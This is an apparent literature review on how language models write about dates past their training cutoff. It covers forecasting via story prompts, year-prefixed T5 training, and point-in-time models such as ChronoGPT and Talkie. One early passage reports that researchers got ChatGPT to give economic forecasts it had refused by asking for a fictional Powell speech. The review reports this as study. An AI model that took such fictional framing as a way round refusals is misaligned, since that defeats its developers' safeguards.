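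Kotsur's 100% is especially hard to explain as a forecast. The awards that usually predict the Oscars had not taken place by September 2021, and a careful forecaster would not have been certain. Text from after that date in ChatGPT-4's training data would explain the result. Pham and Cunningham argue that the models did not use outside information, because both failed other questions, including the winner of the 2022 college basketball championship, winning lottery numbers and the highest-grossing films of early 2022. These failures are good evidence that the models were not looking up answers online, but weaker evidence against leakage, because a model can learn one later fact and miss another.

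ChatGPT-3.5 did much worse in some categories. In its stories, J. K. Simmons won best supporting actor 83% of the time and Olivia Colman won best actress 69% of the time. Simmons had already won an Oscar in 2015 and Colman in 2019. This may be a mild form of recycling, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the same model picked Will Smith, who had never won, in 80% of its stories.

The other questions were about inflation and unemployment, and both models refused every time they were asked directly. Pham and Cunningham then asked for a scene in which Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, gives a speech in October 2022 and reads out both rates for each of the past twelve months. ChatGPT-4 wrote the speeches, but its figures varied widely. For October 2021, one month after the cutoff, the middle 90% of its inflation rates ranged from 2.5% to 6.25%.

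These speeches are extrapolations. In every month, ChatGPT-4's range of inflation figures included the rate that consumers expected in a University of Michigan survey, but in eight months the real rate was at the extreme edge of the range. The unemployment figures were more accurate and followed the real fall over the year. When the speaker was instead an unnamed economist addressing a class of students, the inflation rates were mostly wrong.

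Another version of the prompt also mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and a Western embargo on Russian oil and gas. An embargo makes energy more expensive, so this information should have raised ChatGPT-4's inflation figures. Instead, the figures were lower, and both the inflation and unemployment figures were less accurate. Adding a true later event to a prompt may make its date more convincing, but in this case the model did not use the event sensibly.

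Pham and Cunningham suggest two explanations for why stories produced better predictions. OpenAI may have trained ChatGPT to avoid making predictions, and asking for a story gets around this. Or storytelling itself may improve the predictions. They tested only OpenAI's models and regard both explanations as speculation.

A larger test supports the first. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 post-trained models 464 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions dated from July to December 2024, after the training cutoffs she lists for the models. Each model also received summaries of recent news articles. The story prompt asked for a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which the well-known forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the outcome.

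Lu measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. On the main set of 334 questions, 11 of the 12 models did worse with the story than with a direct question. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.135 with the direct question and 0.199 with the story. DeepSeek-V3 went from 0.180 to 0.269, which is worse than always answering 50%. On the remaining 130 questions, 10 of the 12 models did worse with the story.

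The stories also followed conventions of fiction that don't help a forecast. In some scripts, the two forecasters discussed how they had got the prediction wrong, and Lu had to add strong wording to the prompt saying that they are never wrong.

The models in Lu's test answered nearly all the direct questions, so story prompts could gain little by avoiding refusals. The models also had recent news to work from, which may have made direct answers easier. Much of Pham and Cunningham's gain therefore probably came from getting an assistant to answer at all. A base model has not learned to refuse, so there is little reason to expect the same gain from it. But the story prompts resemble the future-dated documents that someone might give a base model, and Lu's results suggest that such documents are a poor way to get accurate forecasts.

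### Samples from base models

Chatbots readily write imitation pages from the future. Google's Gemini, a post-trained model, wrote an imitation of a technology news site that included an older submission labelled 2034 and a programming language whose first full version was still due in 2036. Both dates fit a present of around 2035. The jokes are about products and complaints of the 2020s, so the page mixes extrapolation with satire. The page can't show what a base model would do, because the user asked for an imitation.

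Researchers have had base models write news from just past the cutoff, but not to study how the models handle later dates. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), a study of errors in machine-written text, prompted GPT-3 with the first sentences of news articles from January 2020. GPT-3's web data ran from 2016 through 2019, so the model could not have copied the rest of each article. The researchers avoided later articles because Covid-19 changed news writing on almost every subject from about February, though they considered text about unseen events worth studying. Articles from March 2020 would have been a good test of whether a base model recycles the news of 2019.

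Muñoz-Ortiz et al. (2023), in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, collected a larger set of 13,371 New York Times articles published after the release of the models they studied, again to rule out copying. They compared the language of the human and machine-written news but did not examine whether the events in the generated news fitted the date.

*What is the Base Model Simulation of Human AI-Assistant Conversation?*, a more recent LessWrong post, describes an experiment in which a researcher gave the base version of DeepSeek v3.1 an open-ended prompt to write conversations between a person and an AI assistant. The assistants were Claude-5, GPT-5 and Grok-5, and the post notes that GPT-5 had not been released before the model's training cutoff. These names hint at a later time, but less strongly than a date would, because people had speculated about GPT-5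 for years and the name already appeared in plenty of older text. Conversations with an assistant also contain few facts specific to a particular year, so it is hard to tell whether the model is recycling older material.

A brief literature search found no controlled study in which base models continue news pages or research papers under future dates, and no samples of logs from base or post-trained models. Models trained only on old text have written about later years, as in The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, but their cutoffs are decades earlier than those of ordinary models.

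Server logs would be a useful addition. Almost nobody writes them as forecasts or fiction, so a 2035 date on a log is less likely to lead to speculative framing than the same date on a news page. The timestamps would reveal little, since a model only has to count upwards from the last one. Software versions would be more informative. In a log dated 2035, versions current in 2023 would indicate recycling, and higher, plausible version numbers would indicate extrapolation. The same log dated 2022 would show which versions the model writes by default.

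## How probabilities shift when the stated year is in the future

A model might name the same football club for 2018 and for 2028 but give it a probability of 0.9 under 2018 and 0.4 under 2028. The club could still be its most likely answer both times, so the effect of the date would be visible in the probabilities but not in a sample of the model's text. Dhingra and colleagues at Google Research measured shifts of this kind by training models on news labelled with its year and then changing the label to years outside the training period.

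### Training on news with a time prefix

The models are versions of T5, which Google trained to fill gaps in text. T5 has had no training as an assistant, but instead of continuing a document as a base model does, it sees the words on both sides of a gap and supplies the missing name or date. The experiments can therefore show how a later year affects the facts a model gives, but not whether a base model would continue a news page from 2035 as a report, a forecast or old news.

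Dhingra's group collected a million news articles for each year from 2010 to 2020, dating them by the web address or the page's code. They split the articles into sentences and hid names and dates. They trained the models for 300,000 steps on articles from 2010 to 2018 and kept those from 2019 and 2020 for testing.

TempLAMA is a set of 50,310 fill-in queries about facts that change. For example, the answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for …" is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019. About one training example in a thousand was a TempLAMA query, which taught the models the format. The test queries were about different people and organisations, so the models had to learn those facts from ordinary text.

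The researchers trained one model on sentences from all nine years mixed together, without dates, and another on the same sentences, each with a time prefix such as "year: 2014". They also trained nine separate models, one per year, and used the 2018 model for any later date.

### Words and facts from 2019 and 2020

The perplexity figures in the table cover only the hidden words in news sentences, so they are not comparable with figures for models that predict every word. The score for changing facts runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words the model's answer shares with the right one.

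| Model | Perplexity, 2010–18 | Perplexity, 2019–20 | Changing facts, 2010–18 | Changing facts, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 11.68 | 14.37 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Time prefix | 11.33 | 13.58 | 29.6 | 22.2 |
| Separate model per year | 13.62 | 23.30 | 28.5 | 21.8 |

Perplexity rises by 23% on the unseen years without the year prefix and by 20% with it, so on a logarithmic scale the prefix removes only about an eighth of the deterioration. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that models generally predict text less well the further it lies from their training years, and that this decline is steeper for later text. The separate models do much worse on unseen news, probably because each was trained on only one year of articles.

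None of the models predicted the TempLAMA facts that changed after training. The date prefix helped with facts that stayed the same, because the model gave the answer that was true at the end of its training period. Asked who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2019, the model with the prefix named Jerome Powell, who had taken office in February 2018, and the model without it named Janet Yellen. Without dates, a model tends to give the name that was most prominent over the whole training period.

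The separate 2018 model ignores the stated year and answers as of 2018, yet it scores 21.8 on changing facts for 2019 and 2020, close to the prefix model's 22.2. The model without dates scores 19.8. A model can therefore get most of the prefix model's advantage by reusing its 2018 answers rather than predicting the future, because most facts last longer than a year or two.

One published example looks like an exception. Asked for Nigel Farage's party in 2019, the prefix model answered the Brexit Party, which he took over in March of that year. The likely explanation is leakage, since the original T5 was trained on web text collected in April 2019 and so had seen some text from the first months of that year. All the models started from T5, so the overlap doesn't obviously favour one of them, but the scores for 2019 may be slightly inflated.

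Training on a longer history did not improve predictions about future years either. When the researchers started the training data in 2004 instead of 2010, the score on news from 2019 and 2020 fell by 0.4 points without the prefix and 0.7 with it. A model could use the extra years to learn how often things change, but it also has more facts to store, and the researchers suggest that longer periods need larger models.

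### The 2018 answer under later years

For years after 2020 there was no answer key, so Dhingra and colleagues looked at what happened to old answers:

1. Take the TempLAMA queries that the models answered correctly for 2018.
2. Separate the queries with a single answer from 2010 to 2020 from those whose answer changed.
3. Change the stated year to 2019, 2020 and so on up to 2029, and record the log-probability of the 2018 answer each time.
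4. Subtract the log-probability the same answer had for 2018.

The models without a time prefix got the year in words instead, as in "In 2025, …".

The probability of the 2018 answer fell for every model as the stated year moved further into the future. In the model trained with a time prefix, it fell faster for facts that had changed before than for facts that had not, and this gap was smaller in the other models. The prefix model had evidently learned that some kinds of fact change more often than others, and it applied this to years that had never been used as labels in training.

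The fall alone would be weak evidence, because an unfamiliar year at the front of a query might lower the probability of any answer. The gap between the groups is more convincing, since both had the same unfamiliar years. The grouping is imperfect because it uses answers up to 2020, so a fact that first changed in 2019 counts as changeable even though the model's training data doesn't include the change. This would tend to narrow the gap.

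If an office changes hands with a probability of 25% each year, the probability that the 2018 holder is still in office should fall to 0.75² = 56% by 2020 and 0.75¹¹ = 4% by 2029. The probability that Alaska still has the same capital should stay near 100% throughout. The researchers compared the models with each other and with intuition, but not with rates of change like these, so their result shows that the probabilities shift in the right direction but not that they are well calibrated.

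### Entropy on questions about the future

The log-probability test follows one answer. To see how widely a model spreads its probability over all the answers, the researchers used entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each possible answer. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. The table works through three invented distributions over four cities.

| City | Sharp | Flat | In between |
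|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chicago | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Houston | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Denver | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Entropy | 0.24 bits | 2 bits | 1.92 bits |

In the sharp case, Seattle contributes 0.97 × 0.044 = 0.043 bits and each of the other three cities contributes 0.01 × 6.64 = 0.066, for a total of 0.24. In the flat case, each city contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, for a total of 2, the maximum for four answers. The last column has nearly the same entropy as the flat one, but Seattle is still twice as likely as any other city, so a model can have high entropy while its old answer remains the most likely.

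The researchers wrote 86 queries, each answered by one of the 200 largest US cities or one of 249 countries, so that they could compute entropy over a fixed list. They sorted the queries by how often the answer should change. The Super Bowl's host city changes nearly every year, the city where the basketball player Stephen Curry plays changes rarely, and the location of the Space Needle never changes. They expected entropy to grow as the stated year moved further into the future, and to grow fastest for answers that change often.

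A version of T5 trained on Wikipedia and a few TempLAMA queries, but not on the news articles, had low entropy for every kind of query in every year, even though it was often wrong about 2019 and 2020. For both models trained on the full run of news, entropy rose with the year. As expected, it was highest for answers that change often and lowest for those that never change. For queries whose answers rarely or never change, the prefix model's entropy stayed almost flat until 2022 and then began to rise.

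That late rise is a flaw, because the Statue of Liberty is no more likely to move after 2022 than before. Some of the added uncertainty probably comes from the unfamiliar year itself rather than from anything the model has learned about change. The researchers claim that the prefix helps only for the first few years past the training data, from 2019 to 2022, while many future-dated prompts are set ten or more years past it.

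As the researchers point out, entropy also depends on how many possible answers a question has, so it can be high even when the model knows the subject well. For example, more countries could host a summit than there are cities with an American football team. There were only 86 queries, all written by the researchers, so the choice of questions could also account for some of the pattern.

### What lower probabilities do to generated text

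In both tests, a later year lowers the probability of the old answer, and lowers it more for facts that tend to change. If a program always takes the most likely answer, its text may be the same as if the date had no effect. If it samples at random, some answers will be different. For example, if the old answer to each of ten questions has a probability of 0.6 under the later year, and the answers are independent, only 0.6% of samples would contain all ten old answers. Most samples would mix old facts with other names.

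Neither test shows what those other names are. The lost probability could go to a plausible successor, which would be extrapolation, or to an earlier officeholder or a name that makes no sense. The 2019 and 2020 results suggest that the right successor rarely gets the highest probability. Missing the successor is less of a failing for 2029, because that person may be someone no newspaper has yet mentioned. In that case, the best a model can do is spread its probability across many names.

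Every training sentence in the experiments also came with a year label, so the model learned to rely on it. An ordinary base model sees a date only when the writer included one. Dhingra and colleagues found that 3.9% of their news sentences mention a year between 2010 and 2018, and 2.1% mention the year of publication. They think these few sentences may explain how the model trained without the label learned anything about time. The label also gives only the publication year, while the article may be about an event from decades earlier or one planned for the next decade.

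TempLAMA comes from Wikidata, a public database with gaps, and where a start date was missing, the researchers assumed that the fact held from the beginning of the period. They used only whole years and did not test expressions such as "before" and "during". Models like these mostly memorize common facts about well-known people and organisations, so the results may not hold for obscure ones.

The time prefix did help when the models were updated with newer text. The researchers trained both models further on a mixture of 2019 and older articles. Both improved on 2019, but the model without the prefix got worse on earlier years. The model with the prefix barely got worse on those years as long as 2019 articles made up no more than 60% of the mixture.

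### Confidence and dates in models that write text

Base models that generate text also give lower probabilities to facts that change, even with no date in the prompt. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) used 47,000 queries of three kinds. Some have one fixed answer, such as a country's capital, and others have several fixed answers, such as the countries that border France. The rest have answers that change over time. The table shows the average probability that each base model gave to the first token of its answer.

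| Base model (7 billion parameters) | One fixed answer | Several fixed answers | Changing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Falcon | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

Facts with several fixed answers (the middle column) are a useful comparison because a changing fact also has several right answers over the years, and that alone would spread the probability. The models are still less confident about changing facts. They also get changing facts wrong more often, so some of the gap may only reflect poorer knowledge. But a simple classifier given the models' internal activations could distinguish the two kinds of fact with 78% to 87% accuracy for the three base models, compared with 60% for a classifier given only the wording of the queries.

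Post-training raised the average probability Llama 2 gave its answers about changing facts from 0.28 in the base version to 0.79 in the chat version, but accuracy rose only from 26.6 to 32.1 on a scale of 100. A test of falling confidence could therefore give quite different results on chat models than on their base versions.

Fierro and colleagues did not name later years, so they show that base models distinguish changing facts from fixed ones, but not that the models use this distinction when given a future date. Cao and Wang (2022) did vary the date in *Time-aware Prompting for Text Generation*. They trained BART, another encoder-decoder model, to write summaries and short biographies after a prompt such as "Today is 18 January 2015."

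Changing a document's stated date changed the time expressions the model wrote. For a BBC report from February 2017 on News Corp, the model wrote that the company had made a loss in "the three months to December". When the date was moved six months later, the model placed the loss in the second quarter. When the date was moved one month later, to 9 March, it placed the loss in the first three months of the year, although that quarter had not yet ended. The model had learned to connect the stated date with the dates it wrote, but not that companies report a quarter's results after the quarter ends.

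Cao and Wang also tested biographies from a later period than the training data. Feeding the date directly into the network as numbers worked better on this later text than stating it in a sentence. But changing the numeric date made little difference to the output, and the differences that did appear were unrelated to time. A lower loss on later text therefore does not prove that a model uses the date. The same doubt applies to the small perplexity gain that Dhingra's group measured, though their tests with years up to 2029 do show an effect of the date itself.

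### Later work on pretraining with dates

Hubinger and colleagues proposed date labels for getting predictions from a model that writes whole documents. A limited search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that pretrains a generative model on documents with dates in front and then tests it on years beyond its data. Nobody seems to have checked whether the T5 result holds for such models. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) reviews time-aware pretraining, but its examples run only to 2023.

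Labeling documents with their web addresses works in generative pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put the source's web address in front of each document, then removed the addresses near the end of training so that the model would also work without them. Training reached the same quality up to 33% faster, and including a suitable address in the prompt improved the results further. This suggests that adding a date label would take little extra compute, but the model would not have seen the label 2035 in training, as it had the web addresses.

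Other recent designs use dates to keep later knowledge out. *TiMoE* (2025) trained separate GPT-2 models on six periods of web text, from 2013 to 2024, and combined them with a mask that excludes models trained on text from after the query's date. A date after 2024 should leave all six models available, so 2026 and 2035 would have the same effect. Yan and colleagues' yearly models have the same limit, since the newest one must be used for every later year.

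In the closest large experiment, *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) ordered the training data by date instead of labelling it. They trained a base model with 6 billion parameters on web crawls from 2018 to 2025, about 315 billion tokens per year, and compared it with a model of the same size trained on shuffled crawls from 2020 to 2024. Their method is close to the chronological training that Hubinger and colleagues suggested.

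The test had more than 7,000 questions that name a year, such as who coached the Charlotte Hornets basketball team in 2024. The model trained in date order matched the one trained on shuffled data on general language tests and gave more up-to-date answers, while the shuffled model did best on older years. The two models were trained on slightly different data, but the researchers found that the extra crawls from 2018 and 2019 were of lower quality and gave no unfair advantage.

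These scores count correct answers, so they don't show whether a model's probability for an old answer falls as the stated year moves ahead. Fabre and colleagues saved a copy of the model at the end of each year's data, which would make it possible to test this. Someone could ask the 2020 copy about each year from 2021 to 2025 and record the probability of its 2020 answer, separately for facts that had changed before and facts that had not. Unlike the T5 queries for 2025 and 2029, most of these questions already have known answers, so the test could also show whether any probability the old answer loses goes to the correct new one.

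## Models trained only on old text, whose future is known

To study how models write about the future, researchers can take a model trained only on text up to 2005, give it text about 2017 and compare the continuation with what happened. Nobody can yet make that comparison for 2035. Several groups have built these point-in-time models, mostly because economists and historians need models that weren't trained on text revealing how events turned out.

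Suppose the 2005 model has to complete a sentence about the president in 2017. Naming the 2005 president would be recycling, giving a new name would be extrapolation that anyone could check, and discussing who might win would be speculative framing. The researcher can also give the same sentence to a version with a 2018 cutoff, to see what the model writes when 2017 is in its past.

A correct answer about events after the model's cutoff is harder to interpret than a wrong one, because the model may have guessed well or a later document may have slipped into its training data. Developers of point-in-time models test for such answers and usually treat them as a sign of leakage.

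### ChronoGPT's completions for later presidents

In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a series of models with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. They trained the first version of ChronoGPT, which predicts the next token, on web pages, news and scientific papers from before 2000. They made each later version by training the previous year's model further on text from the new year.

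They then fine-tuned the series to follow instructions. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports how each fine-tuned version continued an unfinished list of presidents. These are post-trained models, but the prompt is the kind of text a base model would get. The prompt names three consecutive presidents with the year each took office, gives the year of the next inauguration and stops after the word "President". The researchers recorded the two most probable tokens for six elections that changed the president, from 1992 to 2024.

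The versions got 67 of 83 completions right for elections up to their cutoff year, and none of 73 right for later elections. The table sorts those 73 completions.

| Completion for an election after the cutoff | Number |
|---|---|
| A president elected before the cutoff | 55 |
| "John F.", probably Kennedy | 6 |
| "Bill Gates" | 5 |
| "John Kasich" | 2 |
| "Putin" | 2 |
| "Obama", from the 1999 version, for 2021 | 1 |
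| "John W." and a fragment that is not a name | 2 |
| The correct president | 0 |

At least three quarters of the completions are recycling. Some of this may be copying, because the prompt contains three presidents' names. The 1999 version, for example, can only have got "Obama" from the prompt. But copying does not explain most of the completions for 2025. That prompt lists Obama, Trump and Biden, yet 15 of the 25 versions with earlier cutoffs continued it with "George W.", who is not on the list. Nine of those 15 had training data that ran past Obama's inauguration, so they did not name the most recent president in their training data. No version gave the correct answer, Trump, although his name was on the list.

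The future date is only part of the cause. All ten versions with cutoffs from 2015 to 2024 also wrote "George W." for 2009, when the answer was Obama and their training data included years of news about him. A small model that makes this mistake for dates before its cutoff will also make it for later dates.

The most plausible extrapolation is John Kasich, the Ohio governor who ran for the Republican presidential nomination in 2016. The 2017 and 2019 versions named him for 2025.

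The 73 failures are weaker evidence than 73 independent failures would be, because they cover only five elections and each version inherits most of its training from the one before. A fairer count uses one completion per election, from the version whose data ended the year before. These completions were Bill Clinton for 2000, "George W." for 2008, "John F." for 2016, a fragment for 2020 and Joe Biden for 2024. Each time, the eventual winner had already announced that he was running, so the model could have read his name as a candidate. A forecaster who picked at random from ten candidates each time would get all five wrong 59% of the time, so it is unsurprising that none were correct. The kind of mistake is more informative, because three of the five completions name the sitting president, and the law barred two of those, Clinton and Bush, from another term.

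He and colleagues ran a similar test on ChronoBERT, a companion model that fills in a missing word instead of continuing text. The test sentence gave the election and inauguration years but named no presidents, so the model had no name to copy. For elections after the cutoff, all 73 answers were presidents elected before it, going back as far as Washington and Monroe. The only correct answer came from the 2020 version, which gave Trump for the 2024 election. Trump was the sitting president at that version's cutoff and later returned to office. Always repeating the president in office at the cutoff would have given four correct answers out of 73, so one correct answer is no sign of foresight.

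The instruction-tuned versions also completed sentences about six major events, such as the 2003 outbreak of SARS. They gave the correct ending in 76 of 80 cases for events up to their cutoffs, and in none of 76 cases for later events. For a sentence about 2020 that should have ended in "Covid", 19 of the 21 versions with earlier cutoffs named an older outbreak, usually the "Asian flu" of the 1950s. For a sentence about 2022 that should have ended in "ChatGPT", 14 of 23 versions wrote "chatbot".

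These tests record only two or three tokens, too few to show a speculative framing. They also record only the most probable tokens. The experiments with T5 showed that an old answer can lose much of its probability when the prompt gives a later year and still rank first, and that change would not appear in a table like this.

### DatedGPT and the age of web pages

The twelve DatedGPT models allow a cleaner comparison between years. Yan and colleagues trained each one from scratch on about 100 billion tokens, so a quirk in the 2013 model can't carry over into the 2014 model, as it could in ChronoGPT. They also found that the trend in perplexity reversed around each model's cutoff, which is good evidence that the model's knowledge stops roughly there.

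Filtering by crawl date keeps later text out, but a page may have been written long before it was crawled, which makes continuations harder to sort. If the 2016 version wrote news from 2009 under a 2020 header, it might have drawn on older text instead of its newest, or most of its training text might have been that old. To tell which, a researcher would need to know when the pages were written, or could compare the result with what the same model writes under a 2016 header.

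The training data for models built on books and newspapers from a century ago can include text written after the cutoff. The documents' dates come from library catalogues, and a catalogue date can be earlier than the text.

### How surprising later events are to models of 1913 and 1930

Talkie is a base model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe what they call an early attempt to measure how well such a model anticipates the future. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the "On This Day" feature of the New York Times and measured how surprising each one was to the model, in bits per byte:

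surprise = −log₂ p(text) / (length of the text in bytes).

A byte is usually one letter, and more probable text has a lower score. Talkie's average surprise per decade rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off, so it was about the same for events of the 2000s as for those of the 1970s.

The slow rise could mean that the model anticipates the near future better than the distant future. The 1930s shared most of their politicians, companies and disputes with the 1920s, so a model whose training text ends in 1930 should find them fairly easy to predict. But leakage would produce the same curve, because stray documents about the 1930s and 1940s in the training data would make those decades less surprising to the model. The developers do report that Talkie knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

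Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran a similar test on Talkie and their own TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. They took 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the 18th to 21st centuries and scored each description together with its year. They also questioned the models on 1,744 of the events and counted an answer as recall if it contained a correct detail that was not in the question.

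| Model | Surprise before cutoff | Surprise after cutoff | Recall before cutoff | Recall after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 1.14 | 1.61 | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| Talkie, chat version | 1.32 | 1.87 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1.24 | 1.60 | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, instruction-tuned | 1.23 | 1.62 | 20.3% | 0.6% |

For the base version of Talkie, the increase of 0.47 bits means that the average byte in a description of a later event is 28% less probable. Llama 3.1 8B, a modern post-trained model whose training data covers nearly all of these events, gave a roughly flat curve, so the later descriptions are not simply harder to predict. Post-training barely changed the ratio between the two surprise scores, but it multiplied recall. The low recall of the base versions is therefore weak evidence of what they know, since a base model may continue a question without answering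 it.

Two features of the test weaken it as a measure of foresight. Luo and colleagues included the year in the scored text, so part of the increase may come from the later year itself. Van Adrichem and colleagues had found that models assign low probability to sentences naming a year past their cutoff, in either tense. Surprise also depends heavily on vocabulary. In a test of Polish models trained on text up to 1918, the phrase for "second world war" scored only 0.73 bits per byte because each of its words was ordinary in 1900, not necessarily because the models expected such a war. NKWD, the abbreviation for the Soviet secret police, scored 8.17.

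### Free continuations from a Polish model of 1918

In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained the three Polish base models, which have 47, 107 and 349 million parameters, on about 3.1 billion words of Polish print from 1800 to 1918. He did no instruction training, so they are the clearest published examples of base models trained only on old text writing freely about things from after that period.

Kocur gave the largest model eight prompts whose natural completion is a fact from after 1918. It answered fluently but placed the facts in its own period. It dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described it as the collapse of a building that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669 and treated it as a union between dynasties. It dated the heaviest fighting of the Warsaw Uprising of 1944 to 1830/1, the date of an earlier uprising in the city.

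The last answer reuses existing material. The other two contain something new, but nothing in them belongs to a time after 1918, so they aren't extrapolations. As Kocur describes them, the prompts asked for the date instead of stating it, and the model always gave one from before its cutoff. A prompt that set the year as 1989 would be a different test. The examples do show that an unfamiliar name, without a date, doesn't make a base model write from a later standpoint, and that the model instead uses the closest match from its training text.

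Kocur's search for leaked documents also shows how old texts came to mention later years. His software looked for years after 1918, and some of the documents it found were genuinely old: a 1908 loan with repayments running to 1968, a 1911 canal law with cost estimates starting in 1923, and a humorous piece from 1905 set in 1953. In others, the later year was a scanning error, as in an encyclopedia entry where 1289 had become 1989. Training data collected in 1918 would have had the same mix of plans, fiction and mistakes around later dates as today's web text.

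Data cleaning can also remove much of this material. Kocur's pipeline dropped lines in which fewer than 55% of the words were alphabetic, to remove failed scans and tables. Those lines contained 47% of the four-digit numbers between 1919 and 2029. His models were therefore trained on only about half of the later dates in the scanned pages, and the filter probably removed more schedules and price lists than stories. A quality filter on web pages could have a similar effect on a modern model, though Kocur's figures cover only his own corpus.

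### How later text gets into an old corpus

Leakage takes several forms in old corpora, and the developers have traced some of it to individual documents.

The catalogue date of a journal or government series is often the year the series began, so later volumes can pass a date filter. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM, which has a 1913 cutoff, could give 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic. A likely source was an annual report on American mineral resources that started in 1882 and whose later volumes had passed the filter. An earlier version of the model had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a journal of the US House of Representatives that began in 1789.

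Old books can also contain newer material, such as the editorial introductions and footnotes that Levine and colleagues mention. They also found that recent AI-based scanning software tends to insert modern facts into its transcriptions. When asked who was president in 1936, a version of Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and described three of his laws. Roosevelt was governor of New York in 1930, so his name might have been a good guess, but nobody in 1930 could have guessed the titles and dates of the laws.

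Translations caused most of the known leakage in Kocur's corpus. A Polish library of literary texts classified its books by the period of the original work, which let in 79 translations still in copyright and 11 volumes of a Polish translation of Proust from the late 1930s. Kocur estimates that later text from this source makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus. He had already excluded documents that mentioned Hitler or carried a modern copyright notice, but later text without such signs can still get through.

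Instruction training adds another route, so the chat versions are weaker evidence than the base models:

- He and colleagues took most of their instruction data from modern collections, including one written by GPT-3, and used GPT-4.1 to keep only examples that needed no knowledge from after 1999. They gave the same examples to every version and suspect that this made the later versions less distinctive of their own years.
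- Levine and colleagues took their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar old books. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Talkie's answers and trained it further on conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After such training, an earlier version of Talkie wrote in the style of modern lists.
- Luo and colleagues restricted answers to the vocabulary of the old source passage, much as Yan and colleagues did for DatedGPT. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the smaller of their two datasets, and human reviewers checked those for later knowledge.

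Leakage does not undermine the main finding about presidents. If ChronoGPT's training data had included later text, the model would have given correct names, and it gave none. Leakage matters more for the surprise curves, where the effect of a few thousand stray pages about the 1930s could be mistaken for prediction. The low recall figures after the cutoff probably reflect both leakage and lucky guesses, since the models had to supply only one correct detail. The 0.9% for Talkie's chat version is about nine events.

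### Small models and narrow collections

These models may also be too weak for us to learn much from their failures. He and colleagues estimate that ChronoGPT saw about 70 billion tokens in pretraining, roughly a thirtieth as many as Qwen 1.5 1.8B, a modern chat model of similar size. In a general test of instruction following, a grading model preferred the ChronoGPT versions to Qwen only 13% to 17% of the time. Small point-in-time models also scored near chance on the financial facts in FinDendro, even for years within their training data.

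Talkie is much larger, but its base model scored only 49.8% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible ending to a short passage. GPT-2 XL, released in 2019 with about an eighth as many parameters, scored 48.8%, and the modern Qwen3 4B scored 65.9%. Levine and colleagues attribute some of this weakness to scanning errors. In their experiments, a model trained on ordinary scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same text, and simple clean-up rules raised this to 70%. Modern test questions also put models trained on old text at a disadvantage. When Luo and colleagues rewrote HellaSwag questions in the prose of about 1800, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, and Qwen3's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

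The collections are also narrow. Books digitized from Harvard's library make up 98% of TypewriterLM's training text, which includes very few newspapers, so the model would be poor at continuing a news page under any date. Four fifths of Kocur's corpus comes from one Polish library, but most of its documents are issues of periodicals, so his models would suit a test with dated newspaper headers much better. In the published samples, the largest one wrote coherent consecutive news items, though it got the order of events wrong in a story, where a servant entered before knocking.

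### How far the results carry over to current models

The causes of recycling also exist in current models. Their training text names past presidents far more often than future ones and contains no genuine reports from after the cutoff, and more data doesn't change either fact. Even the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 gave facts from about 2019 by default. A large base model is therefore likely to repeat known names when a prompt asks it to fill in a single fact for a year soon after its cutoff.

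These small models' failure to extrapolate well is much weaker evidence about large models. To write a believable report from a later year, a model has to keep track of who holds which office, who is likely to follow them and what would have changed by then. A model that gets the president of 2009 wrong can't do this, whatever date it is given. He and colleagues included four ordinary models in the presidents test, and these models' answers for years after their release are a little more varied. GPT-2 XL gave "James Mattis", who had been Trump's defense secretary, for 2025. A Qwen chat model released in 2024 gave "Kamala", the first name of the sitting vice president and eventual nominee. The smaller GPT-2 gave "George W." for both 2021 and 2025. These are single completions, and the Qwen model is post-trained, but they fit the idea that models with more knowledge name people other than past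 presidents.

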